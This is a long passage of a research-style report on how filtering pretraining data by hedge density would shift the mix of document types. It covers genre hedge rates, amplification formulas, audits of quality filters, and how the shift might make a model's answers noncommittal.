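The forum figure for "think" covers only "I think" and its variants, and the figure for "suggest" leaves out first-person phrases such as "I'd suggest". Counting "maybe" together with "may" would raise the forum's figure for "may" from 1.4 to 1.9. The researchers also removed questions from the forum posts before counting, and the two teams used different labelling rules, so small differences mean little, though large ones are more reliable. Forum users wrote "suggest" far less often than biologists did in abstracts, and "I think" much more often than biologists wrote "think" in any form.

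These phrases have several uses. "I am not sure which version I have" expresses a lack of knowledge. "This is censorship, IMO" expresses an opinion, which the writer may hold very firmly. "I'd suggest these steps" gives advice politely. "I may ask for more information later" describes a plan, and "I assumed I could get my files back" describes a belief that has already proved wrong. People can also hedge out of politeness when they have no doubt. Vincze gives the example of someone asking a colleague to "sort of correct" a "very short" text, which might in fact be long.

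Hedges in forum posts probably reflect the writer's own doubt more often than hedges in news do, because forum users are usually writing about their own problems and opinions. But people who answer questions on a forum may not know much about the subject. A beginner who writes "I think it's the graphics card" may be guessing honestly with little chance of being right, and another beginner may give the same diagnosis without a hedge. In both cases, the wording shows how confident the writer is but is weak evidence of whether the diagnosis is right.

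A developer might like question-and-answer sites because their users admit ignorance in plain words, which research papers rarely do. Ranking by hedge density would select the posts with the most such admissions, including many that don't solve the problem. A thread might open with five people writing "not sure, but maybe" and end with one who writes "Replace the cable. That fixed it." If each post is a separate document, the filter would drop the last one, which contains the solution.

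### Contracts and privacy policies

In contracts, "may" often gives permission or creates a right, as in "the landlord may end the lease with 60 days' notice". Szarvas and colleagues put this use of "may" in a separate class, along with duties, wishes and plans, but they did not label that class in any of their three collections. Their counts therefore do not measure how common this use is.

Companies use "may" in privacy policies to keep their options open. A company that writes "we may collect your location" could be recording it every minute, or might never have recorded it. The word covers both what the company does now and anything it decides to do later, and it avoids a promise that customers could accuse the company of breaking. The developer wants a hedge to signal that the writer is uncertain, but here the writer knows the answer and the hedge keeps it from the reader.

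Researchers have studied hedging in privacy policies as vagueness. In *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception*, Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues (2016) sorted the policies' vague terms into conditions ("as necessary"), generalisations ("typically"), modal words ("may") and imprecise quantities ("some"). In their surveys, people became less willing to share personal information as the wording became vaguer. Readers seem to treat these terms as a warning about the company, which is reasonable, since a company with nothing to hide could usually be more specific.

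Lebanoff and Liu (2018), in *Automatic Detection of Vague Words and Sentences in Privacy Policies*, asked people to mark vague words and rate how vague whole sentences were. They did not measure hedge density in the sense used here, and a count of vague terms would be a poor substitute. "Certain third parties" is vague without weakening a claim, while "we may sell your email address to advertisers" is hedged but quite specific about what could happen. No comparable hedge rate for privacy policies was found.

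Many privacy policies would probably score high on a hedge list that includes "may". A policy can list a dozen kinds of data the company "may" collect and a dozen purposes for which it "may" use them. Contracts are harder to predict because they also contain long passages of duties and definitions that use "shall" and "must" instead. Counting the words in a sample of each would settle the question.

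### Company filings

Companies listed in the United States publish annual reports that describe their business and its risks. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, built word lists to measure the tone of these reports. Their uncertainty list includes "depend", "fluctuate" and "approximate", and their weak modal list includes "could", "might" and "possibly".

Loughran and McDonald made their own word lists because general ones misclassify financial language. Almost three-quarters of the words listed as negative in a widely used dictionary, such as "tax" and "liability", are usually not negative in a financial report. Using a financial list on other kinds of text is just as risky. The uncertainty list includes "depends", but "Our revenue depends on the price of copper" is a confident statement about a mining company. Loughran and McDonald's percentages for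 this list therefore can't be compared with Hyland's hedge rates, even after converting the units.

American law gives companies a reason to write cautiously. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a company can avoid liability in a private lawsuit over a forecast that proves wrong. One way to qualify for this safe harbour is to identify the forecast as forward-looking and include meaningful cautionary statements about what could change the outcome. A chief executive who is almost certain that sales will rise has the same reason to add these warnings as one who is guessing. Warnings are easy to add, and leaving one out could help the other side in court, so companies have more reason to add warnings than to delete them.

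Some of the warnings are informative. The legal standard is "meaningful" caution, which is supposed to exclude boilerplate, and a drug company awaiting trial results faces different risks from a supermarket. Loughran and McDonald also linked their word lists to outcomes such as trading volume and share price volatility. Words about uncertainty may therefore partly reflect how risky a company is. That is different from showing how sure the writer was of a particular sentence, which is what a model would need to learn calibrated wording.

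### Disclaimers and page footers

Health and finance sites use disclaimers for a similar purpose. "This treatment may not be suitable for you" and "the value of your investment may fall" are true and useful, and they protect the publisher. But because the publisher prints them under every article, readers can't use them to tell which claims in a particular article are doubtful. A hedge count would miss some well-known disclaimers, such as "Past performance is no guarantee of future results", which contains no word from the twelve-entry list.

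We found no comparable hedge rate for health or finance advice. The rate for radiology reports is a poor guide because one doctor writes them for another about a particular patient. A web page about back pain addresses thousands of readers whose cases differ, so "exercise may help" can be well supported for patients in general and still be uncertain for any one of them. Such hedges are worth keeping, but a filter would select them along with the disclaimers.

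Disclaimers also appear outside advice sites, in the footers of recipes, product reviews, news articles and company blogs, where they can dominate the score of a short page. This invented footer uses "may" four times in 31 words: "Results may vary. This article may not reflect current research, and some treatments may not be suitable for you. If you think you may have a medical emergency, call a doctor." If a 300-word article has two hedges, its density is 6.7 per 1,000 words without the footer and 18.1 with it. That would take it from well below the average physics paper to about the level of applied linguistics. A 3,000-word article with 20 hedges also starts at 6.7, but the same footer raises it only to 7.9.

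A page's type label may not describe all the text that a hedge filter scores. In *Beyond the English Web*, Repo, Skantsi and colleagues (2021) describe a collection of 48,452 English web pages in which annotators gave 11.7% more than one type. They removed boilerplate before labelling their own French and Swedish collections, so those labels describe the main text. A hedge filter scores whatever remains after cleaning, so if the footer is still there, a page labelled as a recipe can pass because of its legal text.

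### Instructions, technical documentation and product pages

A developer might expect tutorials, manuals and product pages to make up a smaller share of the filtered text, because most of their sentences give instructions or describe something. "Press the red button" makes no claim that could be hedged, and "Weight: 2.3 kg" is barely a sentence. We found no published hedge rates for these types, so we can test the expectation only against related types.

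Engineering papers are probably the closest genre to manuals with a measured hedge rate. Their rates of 8.2 and 9.6 hedges per 1,000 words are at or near the bottom of Hyland's ranking, which supports the expectation that manuals contain few hedges. Unlike papers, manuals don't argue for new results, so their rate could easily be even lower.

Szarvas and colleagues found fewer expressions of doubt and more conditions in bioinformatics papers, many of which describe software and methods, than in other biology papers. "Can", "if", "would", "could" and "will" made up 23.2% of the labelled hedges in the bioinformatics papers, compared with 3.9% in abstracts. The bioinformatics papers also contained many similar words that the annotators did not label as hedges, such as "if" in a definition and "possible" in "as fast as possible". A detector that uses context could ignore these, but a word count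 that includes "if" and "possible" would raise the hedge score of technical writing.

The choice of words for the hedge list therefore matters a lot for manuals and other technical documents. Manuals are full of sentences like "You can also save the file as a PDF", where "can" describes a feature. Putting "can" on the list would move manuals up the ranking, perhaps above research papers. Technical standards are an extreme case. Many internet standards use "MAY" in capitals to mark a feature as optional. A program that ignores capitalization would count it as a hedge, although its purpose is to remove doubt about what the standard requires.

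Troubleshooting pages could score highly even with a short list of hedges. This invented example has two uses of "may" in 28 words, or 71 per 1,000: "If the light does not come on, you may need to replace the battery. You can also hold the button for ten seconds, which may reset the device." Unlike the "may" in a privacy policy, these express real doubt, because the writer can't see the device and doesn't know what is wrong with it. Guides to fixing things might therefore gain weight while step-by-step tutorials lose it, even though a classifier could put both in the same category.

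Product pages and listings probably use few hedges overall, but they are short. A 40-word listing that ends with "colours may vary" has a density of 25 per 1,000 words, higher than the average for any discipline in Hyland's study. Most listings would score zero, and those that passed the filter would do so because of a single standard phrase. The group as a whole could therefore plausibly lose weight, as expected, but parts of it probably would not.

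### Comparing the rates

How researchers count hedges can change the measured rate as much as the type of document does. Several studies of biology papers show this. Hyland's comparison of disciplines found 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words in biology, but his earlier study of 26 articles in cell and molecular biology found more than one in every 50 words, or over 20 per 1,000. Szarvas and colleagues labeled 27.0 per 100 sentences, which is about 8.7 per 1,000 words if sentences average 31 words, as Choi and colleagues report for the biomedical test set. The highest of these rates is more than twice the lowest, a gap about as large as the one between marketing and physics.

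Converting from hedges per sentence to hedges per word can also shrink a gap. Wikipedia has 15.7 hedges per 100 sentences, compared with 27.0 for biology papers. But Wikipedia's sentences are shorter, averaging 21 words, so its density is about 7.5 hedges per 1,000 words, close to the papers' 8.7. The difference between these types would be much smaller for a filter that measures hedges per word than for one that measures them per sentence. Both conversions are approximate because the sentence lengths come only from the test sets.

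Researchers excluded uses that they did not consider hedges. For *Stance and engagement*, Hyland examined every match to confirm that it expressed the writer's position or addressed the reader. A filter with a plain word list does not check this, so its scores will be higher than these rates for the same words, especially in texts that use "may" to give permission. No hedge counts were found for some large categories, such as opinion pieces (16% of the English pages that Repo and colleagues describe) and personal blogs (over a fifth of the corpus that Wettig and colleagues classified).

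The table gives the measured hedge rates and a judgement about whether the hedges reflect the writer's own doubt. Rates in different units can't be ranked against each other, and the judgements in the last column are inferred from how writers use hedges in each type of text.

| Document type | Measured rate | What the hedges mostly do | Do they reflect the writer's doubt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 8.2 to 20.0 per 1,000 words, by discipline (Hyland); 19.5% of sentences in biology (Vincze) | Qualify new claims, protect the writer, show respect for readers | Partly |
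| Biology abstracts | 22.9% of sentences (Vincze) | Qualify implications, state open questions | Partly |
| Textbooks | About a third of the rate in articles (Hyland) | Qualify predictions, mark abandoned ideas | Probably |
| Radiology reports | 13.4% of sentences, on older labels (Vincze) | Qualify a diagnosis | Probably |
| News | 17.7% of sentences (Vincze) | Report forecasts, beliefs and accusations | Often someone else's doubt |
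| Wikipedia | 12.6% of sentences, or 35.3% with vague and subjective wording (Vincze) | Mark gaps in knowledge, approximate, hide sources | Partly; weasel wording often doesn't |
| Software forum | "May" 1.4 and "I think" 1.3 per 100 sentences (from Mamani Sanchez and Vogel) | Admit ignorance, give opinions, soften advice | Often, but the writer may know little |
| Contracts and privacy policies | No comparable rate found | Give permission, reserve rights | Rarely |
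| Company filings | Counts from a broader list of uncertainty words | Warn investors, limit liability | Weakly |
| Health and finance advice | No comparable rate found | Allow for differences between readers, limit liability | In the main text, sometimes; in disclaimers, rarely |
| Instructions and technical documentation | No comparable rate found | Describe options, allow for unknown faults | Mainly in troubleshooting |
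| Product pages and listings | No comparable rate found | Prevent complaints | Rarely |

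## Calculating and checking the change in the mix

To predict how a hedge filter will change a corpus, a developer needs to know each document type's share of the corpus and its pass rate, which is the proportion of that type that passes the filter. Wettig and colleagues published shares for 24 types of web page. The developer has to measure the pass rates by running the hedge score on a sample, because they depend on the word list, the cut-off and how well the pages were cleaned.

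### From pass rates to new shares

A type's share of the filtered corpus follows from this formula:

new share = old share × pass rate / keep fraction

The old share times the pass rate gives the text of that type that passes the filter, as a share of the original corpus. Dividing by the keep fraction gives the type's share of the filtered text. If academic writing makes up 2.7% of a corpus and 60% of that writing passes, the academic text that passes is 1.62% of the original corpus. If the filter keeps 15% of the corpus overall, academic writing makes up 1.62/15, or 10.8%, of the filtered text.

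The table applies the formula to four groups of documents. The shares before filtering come from Wettig and colleagues, who kept about 15% of their corpus when they compared quality filters. The pass rates are invented, on the assumption that research papers, forum posts and legal notices often score high. That assumption is plausible given where hedges occur, but nobody has measured the actual pass rates.

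| Document type | Share before | Pass rate (invented) | Share after | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 60% | 10.8% | 4.0 |
| Comment sections and Q&A forums | 9.1% | 35% | 21.2% | 2.3 |
| Legal notices | 0.6% | 50% | 2.0% | 3.3 |
| Everything else | 87.6% | 11.3% | 66.0% | 0.75 |

A genre's amplification factor is its new share of the mix divided by its old one, which equals its pass rate divided by the keep fraction. Academic writing has the largest factor, but the share of forums rises more, by 12.1 percentage points compared with 8.1. The share of legal notices more than triples, even though few of their hedges express doubt.

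The old shares, each multiplied by its pass rate, must add up to the keep fraction of 15%, as they do here. If the token budget is fixed, a developer can therefore raise one type's pass rate only by lowering another's.

A group such as "everything else", which includes personal blogs and product pages, can also hide large changes. If 18% of the blogs, 4% of the product pages and 10% of the rest of the group passed, the group's pass rate would still be about 11.3%. But blogs would grow from 22.9% of the corpus to 27.5% of the filtered text, and product pages would shrink from 11.5% to 3.1%.

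Shares and pass rates must also use the same unit. Wettig and colleagues measured shares in tokens, so the pass rate has to be the share of a type's tokens that pass, not the share of its documents. Suppose a forum has 100 posts of 100 words each and one thread of 10,000 words. If the filter keeps 26 of the posts and drops the thread, it keeps 26% of the documents but only 13% of the words. Using 26% would double the forum's calculated share. This mistake is easy to make with a hedge filter, because short documents pass more easily.

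### The ceiling on any factor

A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so filtering can't multiply a genre's share of the corpus by more than 1 divided by the keep fraction. At a keep fraction of 15%, that limit is 1/0.15, or 6.7. Even if every legal notice passed, legal notices would make up no more than 4% of the filtered corpus. The same limit for academic writing is 18%.

Wettig and colleagues took this ceiling into account when they searched for the best mix of document types for particular benchmarks. They capped each type at 6.5 times its share of the corpus so that they would not run out of documents. For MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, their search produced a mix with 16.8% academic writing, 6.2 times its original share.

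A stricter filter can distort the mix further. FineWeb-Edu keeps just under 9% of the original 15 trillion tokens, so a text type can grow to at most 11.5 times its original share. FineWeb-Edu's developers also released a version with a lower cut-off, which contains 5.4 trillion tokens according to *GneissWeb* (2025). That is 36% of the original, which lowers the limit to 2.8 times.

The ceiling also depends on which corpus counts as the original. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that one set of standard cleaning rules leaves 13% of the raw web text, and that removing duplicates and applying DCLM-fasttext reduces this to 2.1%. Deduplication and DCLM-fasttext together therefore keep about 16% of the cleaned text. The ceiling is 6.2 when measured from the cleaned text and 48 when measured from the raw text, so a developer who reports an amplification factor should say which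 corpus it is measured from.

When filters are applied in sequence, their factors multiply. FineWeb-Edu multiplied the share of academic writing by 3.6 in the corpus that Wettig and colleagues classified. If a hedge filter then doubled that share, the combined factor would be 7.2 and academic writing would make up 19.4% of the text. The developer would have to measure the second factor on the text that FineWeb-Edu kept, because the papers in it may hedge more or less than the ones it removed.

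### Weighting documents instead of dropping them

Developers can use soft weighting instead of dropping every document below a cut-off. A document's score then changes how often it appears in the training data, or how likely it is to appear at all. OpenAI did something like this for GPT-3 by sampling web pages according to a quality score, so some low-scoring pages got in.

The formula still works if the type's average weight replaces its pass rate and the average weight of the whole corpus replaces the keep fraction. Suppose the developer includes each document above the hedge cut-off three times and the rest once. With the invented pass rates, academic writing has an average weight of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1, or 2.2. The corpus average is 0.15 × 3 + 0.85 × 1, or 1.3. The share of academic writing rises from 2.7% to 4.6%, compared with 10.8% under the cut. Forums rise to 11.9% and legal notices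 to 0.9%.

The same types gain under both methods, but they gain less under soft weighting. No factor can exceed 3/1.3, or about 2.3. The average hedge density also rises less, because soft weighting keeps all the lightly hedged text.

Another method, importance resampling, draws documents so that the selected text resembles a chosen target set in its words and short phrases, rather than favouring the highest scores. Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Data Everywhere*, found that the results depended on the target. With Wikipedia and books as the target, their models averaged 54.7% on a group of benchmarks. Adding scientific papers to the target lowered this to 54.0%. Someone who used the method to select hedged text would also be choosing a mix of document types when they chose the target set.

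### Separating the change in mix from the change inside each type

Average hedge density will rise after filtering, since that is what the filter selects for. Part of the rise comes from changed shares of document types, and part from picking more heavily hedged documents inside each type. The developer can separate the two with these formulas, in which "mean" is a type's hedge density:

between-type effect = sum over all types of (new share − old share) × old mean

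within-type effect = sum over all types of new share × (new mean − old mean)

Take an invented corpus with two types.

| Document type | Share before | Share after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 20% | 50% | 20 | 24 |
| News | 80% | 50% | 5 | 7 |

The average density before filtering is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5, or 8 hedges per 1,000 words. Afterwards it is 0.5 × 24 + 0.5 × 7, or 15.5, a rise of 7.5. The between-type effect is 0.3 × 20 − 0.3 × 5, or 4.5. The within-type effect is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2, or 3.0. So 60% of the rise comes from replacing news with research papers, which the developer could have done without counting hedges.

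The two effects add up only if each type's mean is its total number of hedges divided by its total number of words. Averaging the densities of individual documents would give a two-line comment as much weight as a thesis.

The split also depends on the weights. The formulas above use the old means for the first effect and the new shares for the second. Using the new means and the old shares instead gives 5.1 and 2.4, which raises the between-type part from 60% to 68%. Both versions are valid, but a developer comparing two filters should use the same one for both.

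The size of the within-type effect depends on how finely the developer divides the types. Suppose academic writing is half physics and half marketing, with the densities that Hyland measured for those fields, 9.6 and 20.0. If the filter changes the mix to 20% physics and 80% marketing, the average density rises from 14.8 to 17.9. If the developer treats academic writing as a single type, the whole increase counts as a within-type effect, although the density within each discipline has not changed. It would count as a between-type effect only if the developer labelled the disciplines separately.

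Even when filtering does raise hedge density within a document type, scoring errors can make the increase look larger than it is. The filter picks documents with high scores, and some of them score high because of errors, such as counting the month of May as a hedge. If the same program measures density before and after filtering, those errors are counted as part of the increase. To check for this, the developer could have people count hedges in a few hundred documents from before and after filtering, or use a second scorer that makes different mistakes.

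### What two quality filters did to the mix

The formula doesn't show which pass rates are realistic, but existing filters give some idea. To measure the effect of these filters, Wettig and colleagues first had to label every page in their 200-billion-token corpus. They drafted a list of topics and a list of formats, had a large language model apply them to sample pages, and revised the definitions where the model's labels were uncertain. For example, they merged comment sections with discussion forums because the model couldn't reliably distinguish them. The final lists had 24 topics and 24 formats. They then trained small classifiers to reproduce the large model's labels, and released these tools as WebOrganizer.

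The table gives the amplification factors of the two filters for 11 of the 24 formats.

| Format | Share of corpus | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Technical documentation | 0.6% | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Q&A forums | 0.8% | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
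| News articles | 9.0% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Legal notices | 0.6% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Multiplying a factor by the keep fraction gives the pass rate. FineWeb-Edu passed about 54% of academic writing, so the 60% in the worked example is within the range of real filters. DCLM-fasttext passed about 25% of comment sections and Q&A forums combined, somewhat less than the invented 35%. The assumption about legal notices differs most from the real filters, which both removed about 95% of them or more. Unlike those filters, though, a simple hedge list scores a document higher for containing the word "may".

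*SmolLM2* (2025) describes the two resulting datasets in similar terms, with more educational material in FineWeb-Edu and more varied, conversational text in the DCLM data. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU and two other tests of school knowledge, while those trained on the DCLM data did better on two tests of common sense. The researchers tried several mixtures and chose 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM.

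The filters also changed the mix of topics. FineWeb-Edu multiplied the share of history by 4.0 and that of science and technology by 3.8, and cut sport, games and entertainment to about a fifth of their original shares. A hedge filter could have a similar effect, since medical pages probably contain more hedges than football results. Format and topic are nearly independent in this corpus, with an overlap of about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, so a developer who checks only formats would miss most of a change in topics.

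### How much of a filter's effect comes from the mix

Wettig and colleagues found that the change in mix accounts for part of each filter's benchmark gain. They trained models of about 1 billion parameters on data that matched the filter's mix but didn't use its choice of individual documents. The table gives the models' average scores on nine benchmarks and includes a version that matched only the formats.

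| Training text | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| Filter's mix of formats only | 52.5 | 52.0 |
| Filter's mix of topics and formats | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| Filter itself | 54.2 | 55.1 |

Matching the mix of formats alone recovered 33% of FineWeb-Edu's gain and 16% of DCLM-fasttext's, while matching topics too recovered 84% and 35%. These percentages are sensitive to small differences in score, because FineWeb-Edu's gain was only 2.6 points. If one model had scored 0.3 points differently, the 84% would have moved by more than 10 percentage points.

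In the same experiment, the researchers also measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, on ordinary text from the unfiltered corpus. It was 12.1 for the model trained on unfiltered text, 14.7 for the FineWeb-Edu model and 12.9 for the model trained on FineWeb-Edu's mix. The mix accounted for most of the benchmark gain but only about 31% of the rise in perplexity. Picking particular documents within each category changed what the models learned in ways that hardly showed in the benchmark scores.

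A hedge filter might likewise change benchmark scores mostly by changing the mix of document types, while its choice of documents within each type changes how the model phrases its answers. To test this, a developer could train a third model on the hedge filter's mix, with documents drawn at random within each type, and compare how all three models hedge.

### Older audits of quality filters

The first quality filters for language models favored text that resembled what developers considered good. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description. The filter is a classifier trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia articles and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. The researchers applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers.

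The score depended strongly on topic and style. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. A hedge filter might well reverse the last two effects, because short texts pass it more easily and it may count "I think" as a hedge.

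The researchers also found that the filter gave higher scores to schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas, though its developers hadn't set out to select by neighbourhood. Each effect was small. Doubling the local house price raised a school's average by 1 point, and all the factors they tested together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

More important for a hedge filter, the score was a poor guide to factual reliability and essay quality. Gururangan and colleagues compared 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets with 7,700 from unreliable ones and found no detectable difference in scores. They also scored 12,100 essays from an English exam. The question a student answered affected the score far more than the examiner's grade did, and essays about advertising scored especially high. A developer could test hedge density in a similar way by taking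 documents whose claims somebody has already checked, such as old forecasts, and seeing whether the hedged claims were wrong more often.

To study the people behind web pages, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected 10.3 million websites on which the owners describe themselves, and took one other page from each site. They ran ten filters on those pages, some for quality and some for detecting English. In one test they kept only the 10% of pages with the highest scores.

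Each group's amplification factor is its pass rate divided by 10%. A classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit kept 32% of pages from news and media sites, a factor of 3.2. A classifier trained on Wikipedia kept 26% of pages from research and university sites, a factor of 2.6. The researchers concluded that some quality classifiers act like filters for subject matter.

Two of their filters used Wikipedia as the reference text. One was a classifier, and the other measured how well a simple language model trained on Wikipedia could predict the page. Their average scores for different topics were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.38, where 1 would mean the same ranking. Filters that share an aim can therefore select quite different text. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) also reports a disparity between the datasets that two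 educational filters selected from the same Romanian web text. A word list and a trained hedge detector could disagree just as much, so an audit of one wouldn't cover the other.

Guessing the result in advance doesn't work well either. Lucy and colleagues found that the filters kept a larger share of pages by individuals than of pages by organisations, though they had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. The difference was partly because many organisations run shops, whose pages contain short, repetitive product lists, but it remained for nearly all the filters when the researchers compared sites on the same topic.

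An audit of the text can also miss an effect on the model. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured the features of filtered text and trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. Text their quality classifier rated high contained about as much profanity and toxic language as text it rated low. Removing the low-rated text improved the models' performance on most tasks but also made them more likely to produce toxic output. That increase could not have been predicted from the measured toxicity of the text. Amplification factors likewise describe only the training text, so finding the effect on a model requires testing the model.

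### Audits from 2025 and 2026

More recent audits have found larger shifts in smaller categories. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 training corpora for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans use. They found it in about 0.03% of documents in a sample of FineWeb and 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of FineWeb. The second share is about 0.03 times the first, a far lower factor than any that Wettig and colleagues report for a document format.

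In a test of 16 filters, most were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language, particularly when the African American Language text was a social media post or song lyrics. Language variety and document type are hard to separate here, since a filter that removes lyrics and social media posts also removes much of the African American Language in the corpus. A hedge list built from standard written English could add to the problem by missing the ways other speakers express doubt.

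Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's 2026 test of Wikipedia-style rewriting also covered two Nvidia classifiers. Rewriting raised average scores least with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, but at a strict cut-off of 4 out of 5, that classifier let through about 1% of the rewritten text, more than either of the others. The average change in score can therefore be misleading, because only text scoring at the top of the range passes the cut-off.

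They traced part of the problem to the language model whose ratings the classifier had learned from. On 100 documents, human raters' educational scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages.

A developer could use the same test on a hedge scorer. They would instruct a language model to rewrite forum answers in the style of a research paper while keeping every claim and its degree of certainty. If the scores rise, the scorer gives higher scores to academic style. People would need to check a sample of the rewritten texts, because a model that imitates research papers may well add hedges.

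### Labelling the document types

To audit a hedge filter, the developer first labels the unfiltered documents by type. Published shares of each type can't replace this step, because they won't exactly match the developer's corpus. Parmar and colleagues labelled more than 90 snapshots of Common Crawl and found that home pages, news and blogs made up over 65% of documents, while conversations were rare. These shares can't be compared directly with those of Wettig and colleagues, who used different categories and cleaning.

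The labels can come from the WebOrganizer classifiers or from the register classifier that *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes, which covers 16 languages and sorts web text into 25 types in 9 main groups. *Register Always Matters* (2025) also recommends register labels for analysing training data, based on models trained on one register at a time. Automatic clustering is less suitable. When Wettig and colleagues sorted pages into 24 clusters by similarity, the clusters matched topics much better than formats, so they would hardly have shown a change in document types.

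Checking how a hedge filter changes the mix of genres may require categories that a general scheme lacks. WebOrganizer, for example, puts privacy policies, licences and disclaimers under legal notices, and has no category for company filings. It splits corporate text among product pages, press releases, "about us" pages and customer support, and counts newspaper editorials as nonfiction writing, not news. Someone who wants to know whether the filter favours risk warnings over press releases would have to add their own labels.

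The labels will contain errors. WebOrganizer's format classifier agreed with the large language model on 91.8% of pages overall, but on only 80.5% in its worst category. These figures cover only the pages on which the large model was fairly confident, about four-fifths of the total. When the classifier wasn't given the page's web address, overall agreement fell to 88.9%.

Small error rates matter most for rare types. Suppose legal notices make up 0.6% of the corpus and half of them pass, as in the worked example. If the classifier finds all of them but also mislabels 0.5% of the other pages as legal notices, almost half of the pages it labels as legal notices will be something else. The measured factor for legal notices then drops from 3.3 to about 2.3. Random errors like these make the shift look smaller than it is. But if the classifier treats cautious wording as a sign of academic writing,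 its errors will exaggerate the shift towards academic text.

A classifier's confidence isn't a reliable guide to its errors. Deas and colleagues had three speakers of African American Language check the texts that their classifier had labelled. The speakers found features of the language in 44.7% of the texts that the classifier gave a probability between 50% and 60%, but in only 23.0% of those it gave 90% or more. Many of the mislabelled documents were lists of search terms and musicians' names.

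### Computing the factors

The developer then scores a sample of each type and calculates its pass rate and amplification factor. A random sample of the whole corpus would have to be very large to include enough documents of the rare types. If 0.6% of documents are legal notices, a random sample of 10,000 will include about 60, and a pass rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Sampling 1,000 documents from each of 24 types reduces the margin to about 3 points. The margins are wider for pass rates measured in words, because a few long documents can contain most of the words.

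Calculating the factors at one cut-off isn't enough. Chance has little effect on the hedge density of long documents, so academic writing could have one of the largest factors at a loose cut-off and one of the smallest at a strict one. A table of factors at three or four cut-offs would show the developer where such reversals happen.

The same sample provides the mean hedge densities needed to calculate the between-type and within-type effects. If most of the rise in hedge density is between types, the filter mainly changes the mix of types. If most of it is within types, the developer still has to find out what kind of hedge the filter selected.

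### Reading samples from each type

No calculation can distinguish a scientist's doubt from a standard warning at the bottom of a page, so someone has to read the documents. It makes sense to start with the types of document whose share rose or fell most, and to read both what the filter kept and what it dropped. Lucy and colleagues read 20 random pages from each of several groups that their filters often removed. They found that the low-scoring pages were lists of product names and specifications, which had probably accompanied pictures on the original sites.

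For a hedge filter, the reader can sort the words that the scorer counted into six categories: the writer's own doubt, a report of someone else's doubt, permission, politeness, standard wording and scoring errors. The reader might find that 40 of 50 legal notices passed because of "we may share your information", or that most of the recipes passed because of a footer. Checking a small sample can reveal common problems like these but can't rule out rare ones. If the reader finds no scoring errors in 50 randomly chosen documents, the true share of documents with errors could still be as high as 6%.

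The documents just below the cut-off are also worth reading. Some will be careful texts that explain their limits without using a word on the list, such as a study with the sentence "we tested only male mice". Others will plainly state settled facts. A reader can compare these with the documents just above the cut-off to judge whether the extra hedges there give a more honest account of what the writers knew.

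## How the shift could teach noncommittal answers

No one has published a test of a model trained on hedge-filtered text, and an audit of the training mix can't show what a model would learn from it. The best approach is to reason from how training works and check the conclusions against experiments on related questions.

In pretraining, a model learns when writers hedge. Writers hedge because they doubt a claim, because their genre expects caution, or because a plain statement could get them sued, and none of these reasons reflects how likely the model itself is to be wrong. If a filter raises the share of text hedged for genre or legal reasons, the model trains on more hedging without learning which claims warrant it, and it may end up hedging its right and wrong answers alike.

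### How a model learns when to hedge

Suppose a sentence in a training document begins "Vitamin D supplements", and the next word could be "may" or "prevent". The model gives each word a probability, and training moves those probabilities towards the word the writer used. If writers put "may" in 70% of passages like this one, the model predicts best by giving "may" a probability of about 70%. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the supplements prevent fractures, or on how often the model would answer a question about them correctly.

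The writers' doubt is still useful to the model. Writers hedge and sources contradict each other on unsettled questions, so the model will tend to hedge on questions it also tends to get wrong. This overlap is the best reason to expect a hedge filter to help.

The overlap is only partial, though. Someone who has looked up the birthplace of a minor footballer states it without a hedge, but a model that read the sentence once will probably get the birthplace wrong. A health site might say that smoking "may" damage the lungs, a fact the model has read thousands of times. A model that copied these writers would be confident about the footballer and cautious about smoking, when it should be the reverse. Filtering doesn't help, because it can't add a hedge to the footballer's page and would more likely drop the page.

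### Two corpora with the same hedge density

Two hypothetical corpora each contain 1,000 claims, of which 800 are true and 200 are false. Writers hedge 200 of the 1,000 claims in each corpus. In corpus A, they hedge at random. In corpus B, they hedge mostly when they are in doubt, and their doubts are often justified, so they hedge 60% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones.

| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
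|---|---|---|
| True claims with a hedge | 160 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| False claims with a hedge | 40 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Hedged claims that are true | 160 of 200 (80%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
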